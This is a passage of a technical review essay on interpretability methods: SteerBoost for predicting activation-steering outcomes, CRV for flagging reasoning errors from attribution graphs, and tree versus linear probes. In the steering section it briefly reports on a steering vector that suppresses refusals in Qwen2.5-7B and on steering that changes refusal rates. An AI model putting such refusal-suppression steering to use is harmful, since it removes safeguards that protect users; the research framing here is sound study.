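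Their explanation is that both the dynamics and the conditions capture concept-specific regularities. The scores support this much more clearly for the conditions. Between seen and unseen concepts, the average score drops by about 12 points with conditions alone and by 1.4 with dynamics alone, which is less than the drop with geometry. Dynamics might still lower scores on unseen concepts when combined with other features, but training on one group at a time can't show this.

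### Which outcomes it confuses

The errors follow the same pattern for every model and vector type. SteerBoost identifies 87% to 93% of the attempts that are too strong, probably because strong steering obviously distorts the activations. It identifies 68% to 77% of those that are too weak. Successful attempts are the hardest to identify, and it labels 20% to 37% of them too weak. Part of this difficulty may come from the labels, since the judge has to draw a sharp line between a trace of sarcasm and enough sarcasm.

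How often a predicted success is real matters more to users of the predictor, and it depends on the mix of outcomes. The following counts are invented, but their recalls and the share of successes labelled too weak fall within the reported ranges.

| True outcome | Predicted too weak | Predicted success | Predicted too strong | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak (500) | 360 | 130 | 10 | 72% | 86% | 0.78 |
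| Success (150) | 45 | 95 | 10 | 63% | 39% | 0.48 |
| Too strong (350) | 15 | 20 | 315 | 90% | 94% | 0.92 |

The macro-F1 here is 0.73, close to SteerBoost's best scores on unseen concepts. But weak attempts are so common that only 95 of the 245 attempts predicted to succeed actually did. A predictor of this quality works better for ruling out steering strengths and ranking the rest than for approving one without a check.

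### Which features the trees use

Fan and colleagues measured feature importance by total split gain, summed along each dimension of the grid. With difference-of-means vectors, the first two generated tokens account for over 75% of the total on all three models. Importance is spread fairly evenly over the layers. DeviationAlignment and SteeringAffinity features account for most of the gain, and the dynamics features contribute less. Fan and colleagues conclude that the direction of the shift matters more for the outcome than its size. However, split gain measures only how much a feature helped the trees predict whether a response would succeed, not what causes it to succeed.

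With vectors from a linear classifier, importance is somewhat less concentrated on the early tokens, especially for Llama-3.2-3B, and SteeringAffinity is often the most important feature. Strength and vector length appear unimportant for both kinds of vector, partly because the gain is summed within each feature type, and these two types have one column each while the others have dozens. When Fan and colleagues averaged the gain within each type instead, strength became more important for difference-of-means vectors and vector length for classifier vectors, particularly on Qwen3-1.7B.

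They also tested whether a predictor trained on one kind of vector works on the other. They used Qwen3-1.7B and removed the conditions before training, because these are closely tied to the steering method. The retrained trees kept what Fan and colleagues call non-trivial performance on the other method, which they interpret as partial transfer. The trees still had some information about the size of the shift, since DeviationNorm at the steered layer equals α‖v‖. This may have helped transfer, because α‖v‖ is easier to compare between methods than the strength α alone.

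### A linear probe on one state

A simpler alternative is to train a linear probe on one steered state, without comparing steered and unsteered states. Fan and colleagues did this with logistic regression at each of the 28 grid positions, using the same labels and splits. On seen concepts, the best of these probes was competitive with SteerBoost, and it was better for classifier vectors, so they describe the approach as a legitimate alternative.

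Fan and colleagues give three reasons to prefer SteerBoost to a linear probe. First, SteerBoost uses a small set of named quantities, while a linear probe assigns weights to thousands of coordinates with no obvious meaning. Second, the best position for the probe changes with the model, the vector type and the split, so a user would need labelled data to find it. SteerBoost avoids this by taking the whole grid as input. The third reason, which they consider the most important, is that the linear probe loses roughly 9 to 13 points on unseen concepts, where SteerBoost with all features wins in five of six settings.

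The size of the drop is a weaker argument than it first appears, because the full SteerBoost loses nearly as much with difference-of-means vectors (7 to 12 points). SteerBoost is clearly more stable only with classifier vectors, where it loses 3 to 6. Geometry alone loses at most 4 in any setting, which fits Fan and colleagues' view that quantities defined relative to the steering vector carry over to new concepts better than raw coordinates. The comparison changes both the input and the type of classifier, so it does not show whether the trees contribute anything.

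### Choosing a strength

Fan and colleagues use SteerBoost to shorten the search for a working strength. For each prompt and concept, they generate the short opening at every candidate strength and use SteerBoost to estimate the probability of success. They then generate full responses at the K strengths with the highest probabilities, starting with the highest, and the search succeeds as soon as the judge accepts one.

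They compare this with several other searches:

- An exhaustive search generates a full response at every strength. No search over the same strengths can have a higher success rate, and none costs more.
- An ascending or descending search tries the strengths in order and stops at the first success.
- A concept-level search uses one strength for all prompts. An idealised version picks the strength that does best on the test set itself, and a realistic version takes it from the training prompts, which is impossible for unseen concepts.

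With difference-of-means vectors and K = 20, the SteerBoost search reaches about 98% of the exhaustive search's success rate while generating about 11% as many tokens. It generates about 40% as many tokens as the ascending search. It succeeds much more often than the realistic concept-level search, and its results are only slightly worse on unseen concepts.

The token count includes the short openings at all the candidate strengths. Six tokens at each of 45 strengths add up to 270 tokens per prompt. If a full response were 200 tokens long, the exhaustive search would generate 9,000 tokens and the SteerBoost search about 990. Subtracting the openings from the SteerBoost total leaves about 720 tokens, or between three and four full responses on average. The count does not include the unsteered reruns, which process existing tokens and generate none. Each rerun takes little compute, since a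 model can process all the tokens of a short opening in parallel, but every strength requires one.

The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 20 is nearly half of the 45 strengths. If five strengths work for a given prompt and concept, 20 strengths drawn at random would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only one strength works, this falls to 44%, so a good ranking matters most for the difficult cases. The reduction in tokens is the stronger result, although a random search that stopped at the first working strength would also use many fewer tokens. With five working strengths out of 45, it would need fewer than eight full responses on average.

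A better simple baseline would be a binary search that uses the judge's labels. If outcomes went cleanly from too weak through success to too strong as the strength rose, the search could start in the middle of the range, move up after a weak response and down after an incoherent one, and halve the remaining range each time. With 45 strengths, it would need no training data and at most six full responses, about 13% of the number an exhaustive search generates. Real outcomes are noisier, and a wrong label would send the search in the wrong direction. But Fan and colleagues include neither random nor binary search among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of the saving requires a trained predictor.

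### Beyond the conditions of the study

Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their data include only two steering methods and three fairly small models. Several other studies from 2026 are relevant to choices that their experiments leave open, though none tests SteerBoost on new data.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, point out that SteerBoost reduces the search over strengths but not over layers. They choose the layer with a statistic called d′, which needs only the activations already used to build the steering vector. They project the examples with and without the behaviour onto the steering direction, then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each group. A high d′ means the groups barely overlap. On three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and five behaviours, such as sycophancy, they tried only the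 three layers with the highest d′ and kept the one that did best on validation data. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the best of 22 layers, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. For free text, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the steering vector.

Hundia and colleagues also tried to predict success on individual examples from a single geometric feature: whether the activation of a steered answer fell on the positive or negative side of the midpoint between the two groups. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for chance. In multiple-choice questions, it was at least 0.92 for three of the behaviours and between −0.07 and 0.30 for the other two, where d′ was low. In free text, the method was unreliable and its results varied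 widely, even though it used the finished answer. SteerBoost predicts the outcome in free text from the opening of the answer, which should be harder. Its better results may come from using many measurements across tokens and layers, but the two studies also used different behaviours, models and labels.

The quality of the steering vector itself might be another useful input. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied 38 multiple-choice data sets on six models. They measured steerability as the rate at which a model's preference for the target answer rises with the steering strength. Its correlation with a simple signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76:

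ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

In artificial data with a known true direction, the same ratio tended to be higher when the difference of means pointed closer to that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). This suggests that steering often fails because the vector is a poor estimate of the concept, although Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is only correlational. SteerBoost receives the length of the vector, the numerator of this ratio, but no information about the variance in the denominator. Adding the ratio as a column would be easy, since it can be computed from the examples used to build the vector.

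Some information about how much strength steering will need is available before a model processes any text. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered with the directions of individual sparse-autoencoder features and recorded the smallest strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many similar directions in the autoencoder tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between this density and the required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and about −0.2 at both layers they tested in Llama-3.1-8B. The relationship helps to rank features but not to set a strength, because a regression on the same measurements explained almost none of the variation. Their keyword-based test caught only 57.5% of refusals, so the true relationship may be stronger.

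All the prompts in ASTEER are single instructions of the kind people type into a chat window. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering in chat with steering in an agent, where the model works through several turns and calls tools. Pinto estimated the strength at which each steering vector reached half of its full effect. For a vector that suppresses refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, this strength fell from 17.0 in chat to 6.2 in the agent. For a vector on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 4.8 to 5.9. A strength chosen in chat can therefore be far too strong or slightly too weak for the same model in an agent. SteerBoost might detect such a shift because it measures the effect of steering on the prompt at hand, but its training data contain no agent tasks from which it could learn what successful steering looks like in that setting.

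## Predicting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

Researchers can measure activations against a steering vector, but they have no such reference direction for a reasoning error, so Zhao and colleagues take their measurements from a map of how information moved through the model. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a recognisable algorithm. They hypothesise that a faulty reasoning step leaves a different pattern of connections from a sound one. Building a map for every step takes orders of magnitude more compute than an ordinary probe, so they offer CRV as a research tool for debugging models, not as a practical error detector.

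### From a reasoning step to a row of numbers

CRV first replaces each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens of web text, and further training on chat data made no consistent difference to the final scores.

A transcoder reproduces its MLP only approximately. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, a follow-up study on computer code that shares an author, describe how attribution graphs deal with this. The difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output enters the graph as a separate "error node". (The error here is the transcoder's, not a mistake in reasoning.) The method also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the current input. Between transcoder features, everything that remains is linear, so each feature's direct effect on a later one is a simple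 product:

edge weight = a × (w · Ju)

Here a is the activation of the earlier feature, u is the vector it writes to the residual stream, J is the fixed linear map from that point to the later layer, and w is the vector with which the later feature reads the stream. If a = 2, u = (1, 0.5), w = (0.3, 0.4) and J changes nothing, the weight is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. Because attention is fixed, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended to those tokens.

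The graph's nodes are the input tokens, active transcoder features, error nodes and most likely next tokens. Zhao and colleagues trace influence back from up to ten candidate next tokens and keep at most 4,096 features. They then prune the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

The graph is built at the last token of the reasoning step. A model's output at any position is a prediction of the next token, so the graph traces how the model predicts what follows the step. If the step ends in "= 98", the model predicted the 98 at an earlier position, and the features behind that prediction appear in the graph only if they also influence what comes next.

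Zhao and colleagues also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The AUROC fell from 92.5 to 86.0 on arithmetic and from 75.9 to 68.7 on Boolean logic, and stayed at about 70 on word problems. They describe the later position as better on nearly all measures, but it scores better on only five of the nine they report. The 86.0 is interesting because the classifier is predicting errors before the model makes them, though some of that signal may simply be the difficulty of the coming step.

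The pruned graphs vary in size, so the next stage summarises each one in a fixed set of statistics:

| Family | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features; feature nodes and error nodes left after pruning; probability of the likeliest next token; entropy of the next-token distribution |
| Node | Mean influence on the output; influence of the error nodes; mean, maximum and spread of feature activations; active features in each layer |
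| Topological | Number and weights of edges; density; centrality; number of disconnected pieces; average shortest path; shortest path from an input token to an output token |

Suppose a pruned graph has input tokens A and B, features F and G, and output token Z, with edges A→F, B→F, F→G, F→Z and G→Z. Its density is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, or 5/(5 × 4) = 0.25. The shortest path from input to output has two edges. A node's betweenness centrality is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. This is four for F (the paths from A and B to G and Z) and zero for G, so F is the hub. Zhao and colleagues expected errors to be associated with sparse or fragmented graphs and with long paths from the prompt to the output.

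Zhao and colleagues fed these statistics into a gradient-boosting classifier from the scikit-learn library. They used its default settings after a brief search found none that were clearly better.

### The data and their labels

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B produce new solutions to three kinds of problem:

| Data set | Problems | Steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Expressions with "and", "or" and "not" | 126,624 | 0.2%, or about 250 |
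| Arithmetic | Single-digit integers with +, − and × | 155,434 | 1.2%, or about 1,900 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 8,737 | 6.6%, or about 580 |

The Boolean and arithmetic expressions have 3, 5, 7 or 10 operators, with 10,000 expressions at each level except the 3-operator Boolean one, where fewer exist. A random 80% of the steps in these two data sets were used for training and the other 20% for testing.

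Zhao and colleagues labelled the synthetic steps using two methods. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step in context. Separately, Llama 3.1 8B had to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked whether its value still matched that of the original. The researchers kept a step only if both methods agreed. The program's check is weaker for Boolean expressions, because there are only two truth values and a wrong simplification can easily have the right one. For GSM8K, the researchers used only the judge.

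Four of the researchers also labelled about 700 synthetic steps by hand. They agreed with the judge on 84% of them, but with a kappa of only 0.26. The kappa between the researchers was 0.42, and the judge in the steering study reached 0.83. Rare errors lower kappa, because two annotators who almost always answer "correct" will often agree by chance. Most disagreements involved steps after a first mistake, where a calculation can be done correctly on a wrong number. Zhao and colleagues therefore discarded every step after the first error in a solution. This is a possible confound, because a wrong step is then always the last one kept.

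The model's overall accuracy allows a rough check on these labels. Llama 3.1 8B solved 75.8% of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, which leaves 319 wrong answers. But the data contain about 580 wrong steps, at most one per solution. If each problem supplied one solution, which fits the number of steps, at least 250 of these errors come from solutions that reached the right answer. Some may be real errors that the model corrected or that didn't affect the answer, but others are probably labeling mistakes by the judge.

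The arithmetic data have the opposite problem. At the reported accuracies, 40,000 expressions would produce about 9,250 wrong answers, but the data contain only about 1,900 wrong steps. The agreement rule probably removed many of the others. Zhao and colleagues note that the rule tends to filter out ambiguous errors, so the remaining errors may be easier to detect than typical ones.

All these labels mark whether a single step is valid. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish an invalid step from the point at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. They find that point by restarting the model from many places in a solution and counting how often it still reaches the right answer. A model can recover from an invalid step, so a good detector of invalid steps may not find the step that made the answer wrong.

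### Scores against the baselines

Zhao and colleagues compare CRV with two groups of baselines. One uses only the model's output, such as the probability of the most likely token or the "energy", which combines all the raw output scores into one number. The other uses hidden states, for example by tracking how the state changes from layer to layer. The best baseline varies by measure, so the table gives the best one for each cell. All values are multiplied by 100.

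| Data set | AUROC, CRV (best baseline) | AUPR, CRV (best baseline) | FPR@95, CRV (best baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 (58.8) | 0.97 (0.38) | 79.2 (88.4) |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 (76.5) | 28.9 (5.6) | 37.1 (63.3) |
| GSM8K | 70.2 (62.6) | 14.3 (10.8) | 79.6 (86.3) |

CRV outperforms the other methods in every comparison, and by a wide margin on arithmetic, where its AUPR is about 24 times chance. On GSM8K, its AUPR is only about twice chance. The Boolean AUPR is about four times chance but still below 1% because errors are so rare. The Boolean test set contains only about 50 errors, so the AUROC has a standard error of roughly 4 points.

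Even the arithmetic classifier would be awkward to use for detecting errors, because catching 95% of them would mean also flagging about 366 correct steps in every 1,000 steps. The GSM8K classifier would flag about 740 correct steps per 1,000 to catch the same share.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators separately. CRV clearly outperformed the baselines at each operator count, so expression length alone does not explain its advantage.

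CRV has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from thousands of labelled steps of the same kind as those in the test, while most of the baselines need no training. The only trained baseline in the main results is a linear probe.

### How strong was the linear probe?

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at one layer, averaged over all the tokens in the step. It scored an AUROC of 52.9 on Boolean, 54.2 on arithmetic and 55.9 on GSM8K, barely above chance. Zhao and colleagues used a small validation set to choose the layer, which was layer 9 for arithmetic and layer 0 for the other two.

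Layer 0 contains the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP has acted. Their average depends only on which tokens the step contains, not on their order. So on two of the three data sets, the probe had no access to the model's computation and was in effect a crude text classifier. Layer 0 seems unlikely to be the most informative layer. A small validation set has few errors, particularly in the Boolean data, so noise can easily determine which of the 32 layers is chosen.

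Averaging may also hide the signal. The probes in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) read Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign, just before the model writes its result. Some separately decode the digit the model is about to write and the correct digit, and predict an error if the two differ. Most of the probes were over 90% accurate on three-digit additions, where guessing would give 50%. On the addition steps of GSM8K-style problems, accuracy was between 80% and 90%.

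A probe like this has two advantages over the one Zhao and colleagues used. It reads the state at the most useful token, and it can compare two quantities, whereas a single linear classifier cannot directly test whether two digits are equal. Zhao and colleagues also tried a probe on the last token of the step, but it did slightly worse than the average. But the last token is not the equals sign, and the same difficulty in choosing a layer may have affected that probe.

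Linear probes have predicted errors in a model of the same family and size. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a logistic regression on the last token of complete solutions to mathematics problems. With only 100 training problems, it predicted wrong final answers by Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of 0.81 on 200 new problems. The probe may partly have detected how difficult the problems were, but it also gave wrong solutions higher error scores than right ones to the same problem. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that hidden states in a related 8B model predict whether an intermediate answer will be correct before the model has written it.

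These studies use different tasks and labels from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, the results make it doubtful that hidden states contain as little information about errors as an AUROC of 54 suggests. The averaged probe was a weak baseline, so CRV's lead over it is poor evidence that attribution graphs predict errors better than hidden states do. An equals-sign probe on the same arithmetic steps would be a much fairer test.

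A classifier trained on the text would be another useful baseline. Subhnil and colleagues fitted boosted trees to eleven features of finished solutions, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking. The trees predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.78, compared with 0.81 for a hidden-state probe. The text of a single arithmetic step is shorter and probably less predictive, but this baseline would show how much the graphs add to the text.

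### Other classifiers on the same features

Zhao and colleagues also trained a logistic regression and a random forest on the graph statistics. Each cell gives AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95, in that order.

| Classifier | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 / 0.75 / 68.9 | 89.5 / 11.5 / 41.6 | 73.8 / 18.7 / 78.7 |
| Random forest | 61.7 / 4.49 / 100 | 93.0 / 43.7 / 30.6 | 71.7 / 17.7 / 76.2 |
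| Boosted trees | 75.9 / 0.97 / 79.2 | 92.5 / 28.9 / 37.1 | 70.2 / 14.3 / 79.6 |

Boosted trees are not the best in any of the nine comparisons. Logistic regression has the highest AUROC on Boolean and GSM8K, and the random forest has the highest on arithmetic. On GSM8K, boosted trees are the worst of the three classifiers on every measure. Zhao and colleagues chose boosted trees for their consistent performance. That is a reasonable ground for preferring them to the forest, which ranks Boolean errors badly overall, but logistic regression is about as consistent.

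Trees clearly outperform logistic regression on arithmetic, with an AUPR of 28.9 for boosted trees and 43.7 for the forest, compared with 11.5 for logistic regression. The AUROCs are much closer, so the trees help mainly at the top of the ranking, among the steps scored as most likely to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute the trees' advantage to interactions between features.

This comparison also helps explain CRV's high scores. Logistic regression's AUROC is 18 to 35 points higher with graph statistics than with averaged hidden states. Both results use the same type of classifier, unlike those in the steering study, so the improvement must come from the input.

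### Transfer between tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained the boosted trees on one data set and tested them on the others to see whether errors look alike in different kinds of reasoning. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
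| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on Boolean beat the best baseline, by about 3 points. Classifiers transfer to some degree between these two synthetic tasks, perhaps because the model solves both by simplifying an expression in numbered steps. Classifiers transferred between Boolean and GSM8K score slightly below chance in both directions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that error patterns are specific to each domain.

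Feature scale is another possible explanation. Trees learn absolute thresholds, and graphs from word problems may have more nodes or longer paths than graphs from arithmetic expressions, whether the step is right or wrong. Nearly all GSM8K steps could then fall on the same side of a threshold learned from arithmetic. Standardising each feature within each task would help separate this effect from a real difference between the errors.

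A classifier trained on all three data sets scores close to classifiers trained on each one alone for arithmetic and GSM8K, but about 11 points lower for Boolean. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that one classifier can learn several error patterns at once. The tasks don't have to share a pattern, because a tree can first split on a feature that separates the tasks and then apply different rules in each branch.

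He and colleagues found a similar drop when they moved classifiers between programming languages. They used boosted trees on graph statistics to classify individual lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B and labelled by GPT-4o. The AUROC was 79.9 for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++ when training and test data used the same language, and between 53.2 and 62.2 when the languages differed. He and colleagues call this robust generalisation because every transferred classifier beat a baseline that uses the probability of the most likely token. But the margin was only 2 to 6 points, and a different untrained baseline did better than the classifier that moved from Python to C++. The tasks were also equivalent across languages, which should have made transfer easier. The study did not include a linear probe.

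Some signals carry over between settings. Sun and colleagues trained error detectors on bare additions, and the same detectors were about 85% accurate on the addition steps in word problems. This transfer was much narrower than CRV's, since every step had the form a + b = c and the probe was always applied at the equals sign. The contrast with CRV's 57.0 may therefore come from the greater variety of errors in full GSM8K solutions, or from differences in what was measured and where.

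Attribution graphs may also fail to sort errors into clear types. In an exploratory analysis of 57 failures on instruction-following, coding and mathematics benchmarks, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) found that no single structural dimension cleanly separated the failures into groups. Only 23 of the failures had detailed graphs, and a sample that small could have missed groups that weren't very distinct.

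### Which statistics matter

Zhao and colleagues retrained the arithmetic classifier three times, leaving out one family of statistics each time:

| Features | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| Without global | 89.6 | 24.4 | 44.5 |
| Without node | 88.3 | 23.3 | 49.1 |
| Without topological | 90.9 | 26.8 | 39.2 |

The node statistics matter most and the topological ones least. This counts slightly against the idea that errors have a structural fingerprint, since density, centrality and path length describe the graph's structure most directly. How active the features are and how strongly they influence the output seem more informative. Removing any one family lowers AUROC by only 1.6 to 4.2 points, which suggests that the families overlap and that the remaining two can largely make up for the one removed.

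The global family includes the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy, which are also baselines. On their own, they reach an AUROC of only about 60 to 62 on arithmetic, so they cannot account for most of CRV's performance. Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment only on arithmetic, and the order of importance could differ for word problems.

### Correcting two errors by hand

The boosted trees use summary statistics, so they can flag a step but cannot identify the transcoder feature responsible. Zhao and colleagues looked for that feature by hand in two arithmetic solutions and then changed its activation. Both attempts succeeded, but they were hand-picked and Zhao and colleagues reported no success rate, so they are limited evidence about errors in general.

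In the first case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the remaining 7, which gave 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step, and the importance scores pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. Zhao and colleagues traced this to a single feature in the last layer that was strongly associated with multiplication. When they reran the model up to the error and set that feature to zero, the model computed 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

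The second error involved a feature that was too weak. For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model correctly computed 41 but then treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it had failed to treat the sign as multiplication by −1. They increased the activation of a multiplication feature just before the faulty step, and the model then multiplied 41 by −1 to get the correct answer, −41.

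He and colleagues made a similar correction to a binary search program. Gemma-2-2B had written "high = mid" where the algorithm needs "high = mid - 1". They traced the mistake to a middle-layer feature that they interpreted as a preference for greedy matching. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line.

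## Do trees predict better than simpler classifiers?

The argument for using trees on measurements from inside a model is that the inputs mix quantities of different types, the outcome depends on interactions between them, and linear models miss those interactions. If all three are true, boosted trees should predict better than logistic regression from the same measurements.

These tables often mix types of feature, such as cosines and norms, but this is a weak reason to use trees. A linear model handles the mix well if researchers standardise each column (subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation) and take logarithms of skewed ones. Trees don't need these steps, so their advantage here is mostly convenience.

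Interactions between features are a better reason to expect trees to predict better, although researchers often remove them when they design the features. For example, the size of a steering shift is the strength α times the length of the vector v, and a linear model can't multiply two columns. But it can add their logarithms, and log α + log‖v‖ contains the same information as the product. SteerBoost's table also includes the product itself, as DeviationNorm at the steered layer.

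With three outcomes, a linear model can also predict success only at intermediate strengths, which a logistic regression that separates success from failure cannot do. Multiclass logistic regression gives each outcome its own linear score, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. Suppose x is a centred measure of strength, and the scores are −x for too weak, 1 for success and x for too strong. The probability of success is then 0.58 at x = 0 and 0.12 at x = ±3. This model still cannot represent a feature whose effect reverses depending on another feature, as may happen with the size and direction of a steering shift.

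The cleanest way to test how much such reversals matter is to fit both kinds of classifier to the same table. On Zhao and colleagues' graph statistics, trees were much better than logistic regression at detecting arithmetic errors but had no clear advantage on Boolean logic or word problems. Fan and colleagues gave their linear probe different inputs from SteerBoost's, so their results don't settle whether trees predict better for steering.

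### Raw activations

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of probe on 113 data sets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They mainly wanted to know whether sparse-autoencoder features make better inputs than raw activations, and they needed strong baselines for that. The task in each data set is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet is happy or whether one sentence entails another. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and trained the probes on the residual stream at the last token.

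| Method | How it predicts | Settings searched |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of all coordinates, with a squared penalty on the weights | Penalty strength |
| PCA regression | Logistic regression on the main directions of variation | Number of directions, up to 100 |
| Nearest neighbours | Labels of the most similar training activations | Number of neighbours, up to 100 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 50 to 250 trees, 2 to 5 levels, learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and five others |
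| Multi-layer perceptron | Small neural network | 1 to 3 hidden layers of 16 to 64 units, learning rate and weight penalty |

Kantamneni and colleagues found that logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC at layer 20, where the baselines did best overall. This result only counts wins, so it doesn't show how far behind trees were or whether they ever came first. The researchers tried ten settings of each method on each data set, training on up to 1,024 examples and usually holding out a fifth of them to choose the setting with the best AUROC. The test sets averaged 1,945 examples.

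The tuning budget favoured logistic regression, which has only one setting, the penalty. Ten evenly spaced values cover a wide range of penalties well. XGBoost had eight settings, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten random combinations of them. Ten random draws have about a 65% chance of including one from the best tenth of all combinations, so a longer search would probably have helped the trees on some data sets.

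Still, the result fits the rotation argument. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream is 3,584 numbers wide, so these tables had at least three and a half times as many columns as rows, and few of the columns mean much individually. Logistic regression is therefore the better default for detecting the content of a text from raw activations. The comparison is weaker evidence about forecasting the model's behaviour, because nearly all the labels describe the text rather than what the model does next.

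Sparse-autoencoder features should suit trees better, because some of them capture a whole concept in one column. In the same study, a single feature for living rooms and parlours detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.999, and a feature for conspiracy theories detected fake news with 0.968. A tree could use either with one split. However, Kantamneni and colleagues trained only logistic regression on these features, so we can't tell whether trees would do better. Sparse features added nothing overall in their tests. When they used validation scores to choose between the five baselines and the sparse-feature probes, they chose a sparse-feature probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and average test performance fell slightly.

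### A signal that is mostly a shift of the mean

One reason a linear probe can be hard to beat is that the signal may be nearly linear. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied how hidden states differ between factual and hallucinated answers. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three data sets of answers that the models read but did not write. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and data set.

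| Classifier and input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty, whole state | 0.952 |
| Small neural network, whole state | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty, whole state | 0.928 |
| Position along the difference of class means | 0.834 |
| Norm ratios and cosines between neighbouring layers (108 to 124 numbers) | 0.798 |
| Shape of the norm's curve across layers (12 numbers) | 0.773 |
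| Logistic regression after removing the difference of means | 0.499 |

The difference of means is a single direction that provides most of the signal. Logistic regression does better because it can also use coordinates that contain only noise. Suppose one coordinate contains the signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so the difference of means gives it no weight, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise. A linear classifier can do this with two weights, while a tree has to approximate the subtraction with many splits.

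The drop to 0.499, which Lee and colleagues treat as evidence that the mean shift is necessary, is less informative than it looks because removing this direction makes the two class averages equal. The gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights is proportional to the difference between those averages, so the best logistic regression then has zero weights and predicts at chance, even if a nonlinear classifier could still tell the classes apart.

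The neural network is a better test of nonlinear structure. Its score was within 0.002 of logistic regression's on all nine combinations, so modelling nonlinearity added almost nothing. Lee and colleagues did not test a tree ensemble, but trees would have had little nonlinear structure to exploit. The signal was also spread widely over the coordinates, as 100 chosen at random gave an AUROC of 0.840. This puts trees at a disadvantage because they split on one coordinate at a time.

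Lee and colleagues tried twelve alternative designs, including the two sets of norms and cosines in the table. Eleven could be scored on the same data, and their AUROC ranged from 0.680 to 0.890. They built these designs to test specific ideas about the geometry, not as strong competitors, so beating all of them is not very impressive.

Predictors like SteerBoost use quantities similar to the norms and cosines that performed poorly. Those norms and cosines describe how the state changes from layer to layer, but they lose much of the signal because they aren't measured against the direction that separates factual from hallucinated answers. SteerBoost, however, measures its cosines against a relevant direction, the steering vector. Without such a direction, derived features may be a poor substitute for raw activations.

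These results may not hold for a model's own text. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction learned from prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than chance. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which small neural networks beat linear probes at detecting hallucinated tokens in free-form text. Steering outcomes and reasoning errors both involve generated text, so nonlinear methods may help more there.

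### Nonlinear predictors that help

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, report gains from a nonlinear method called a recursive feature machine. It predicts a label from the similarity between a new activation x and each training activation z:

similarity(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

The constant L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts, and the method learns it in a loop:

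1. Start with M as the identity matrix, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit a ridge regression, which predicts the label as a weighted sum of the similarities.
3. At each training activation, compute the gradient, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest.
4. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, average the resulting matrices to get a new M, and return to step 2.

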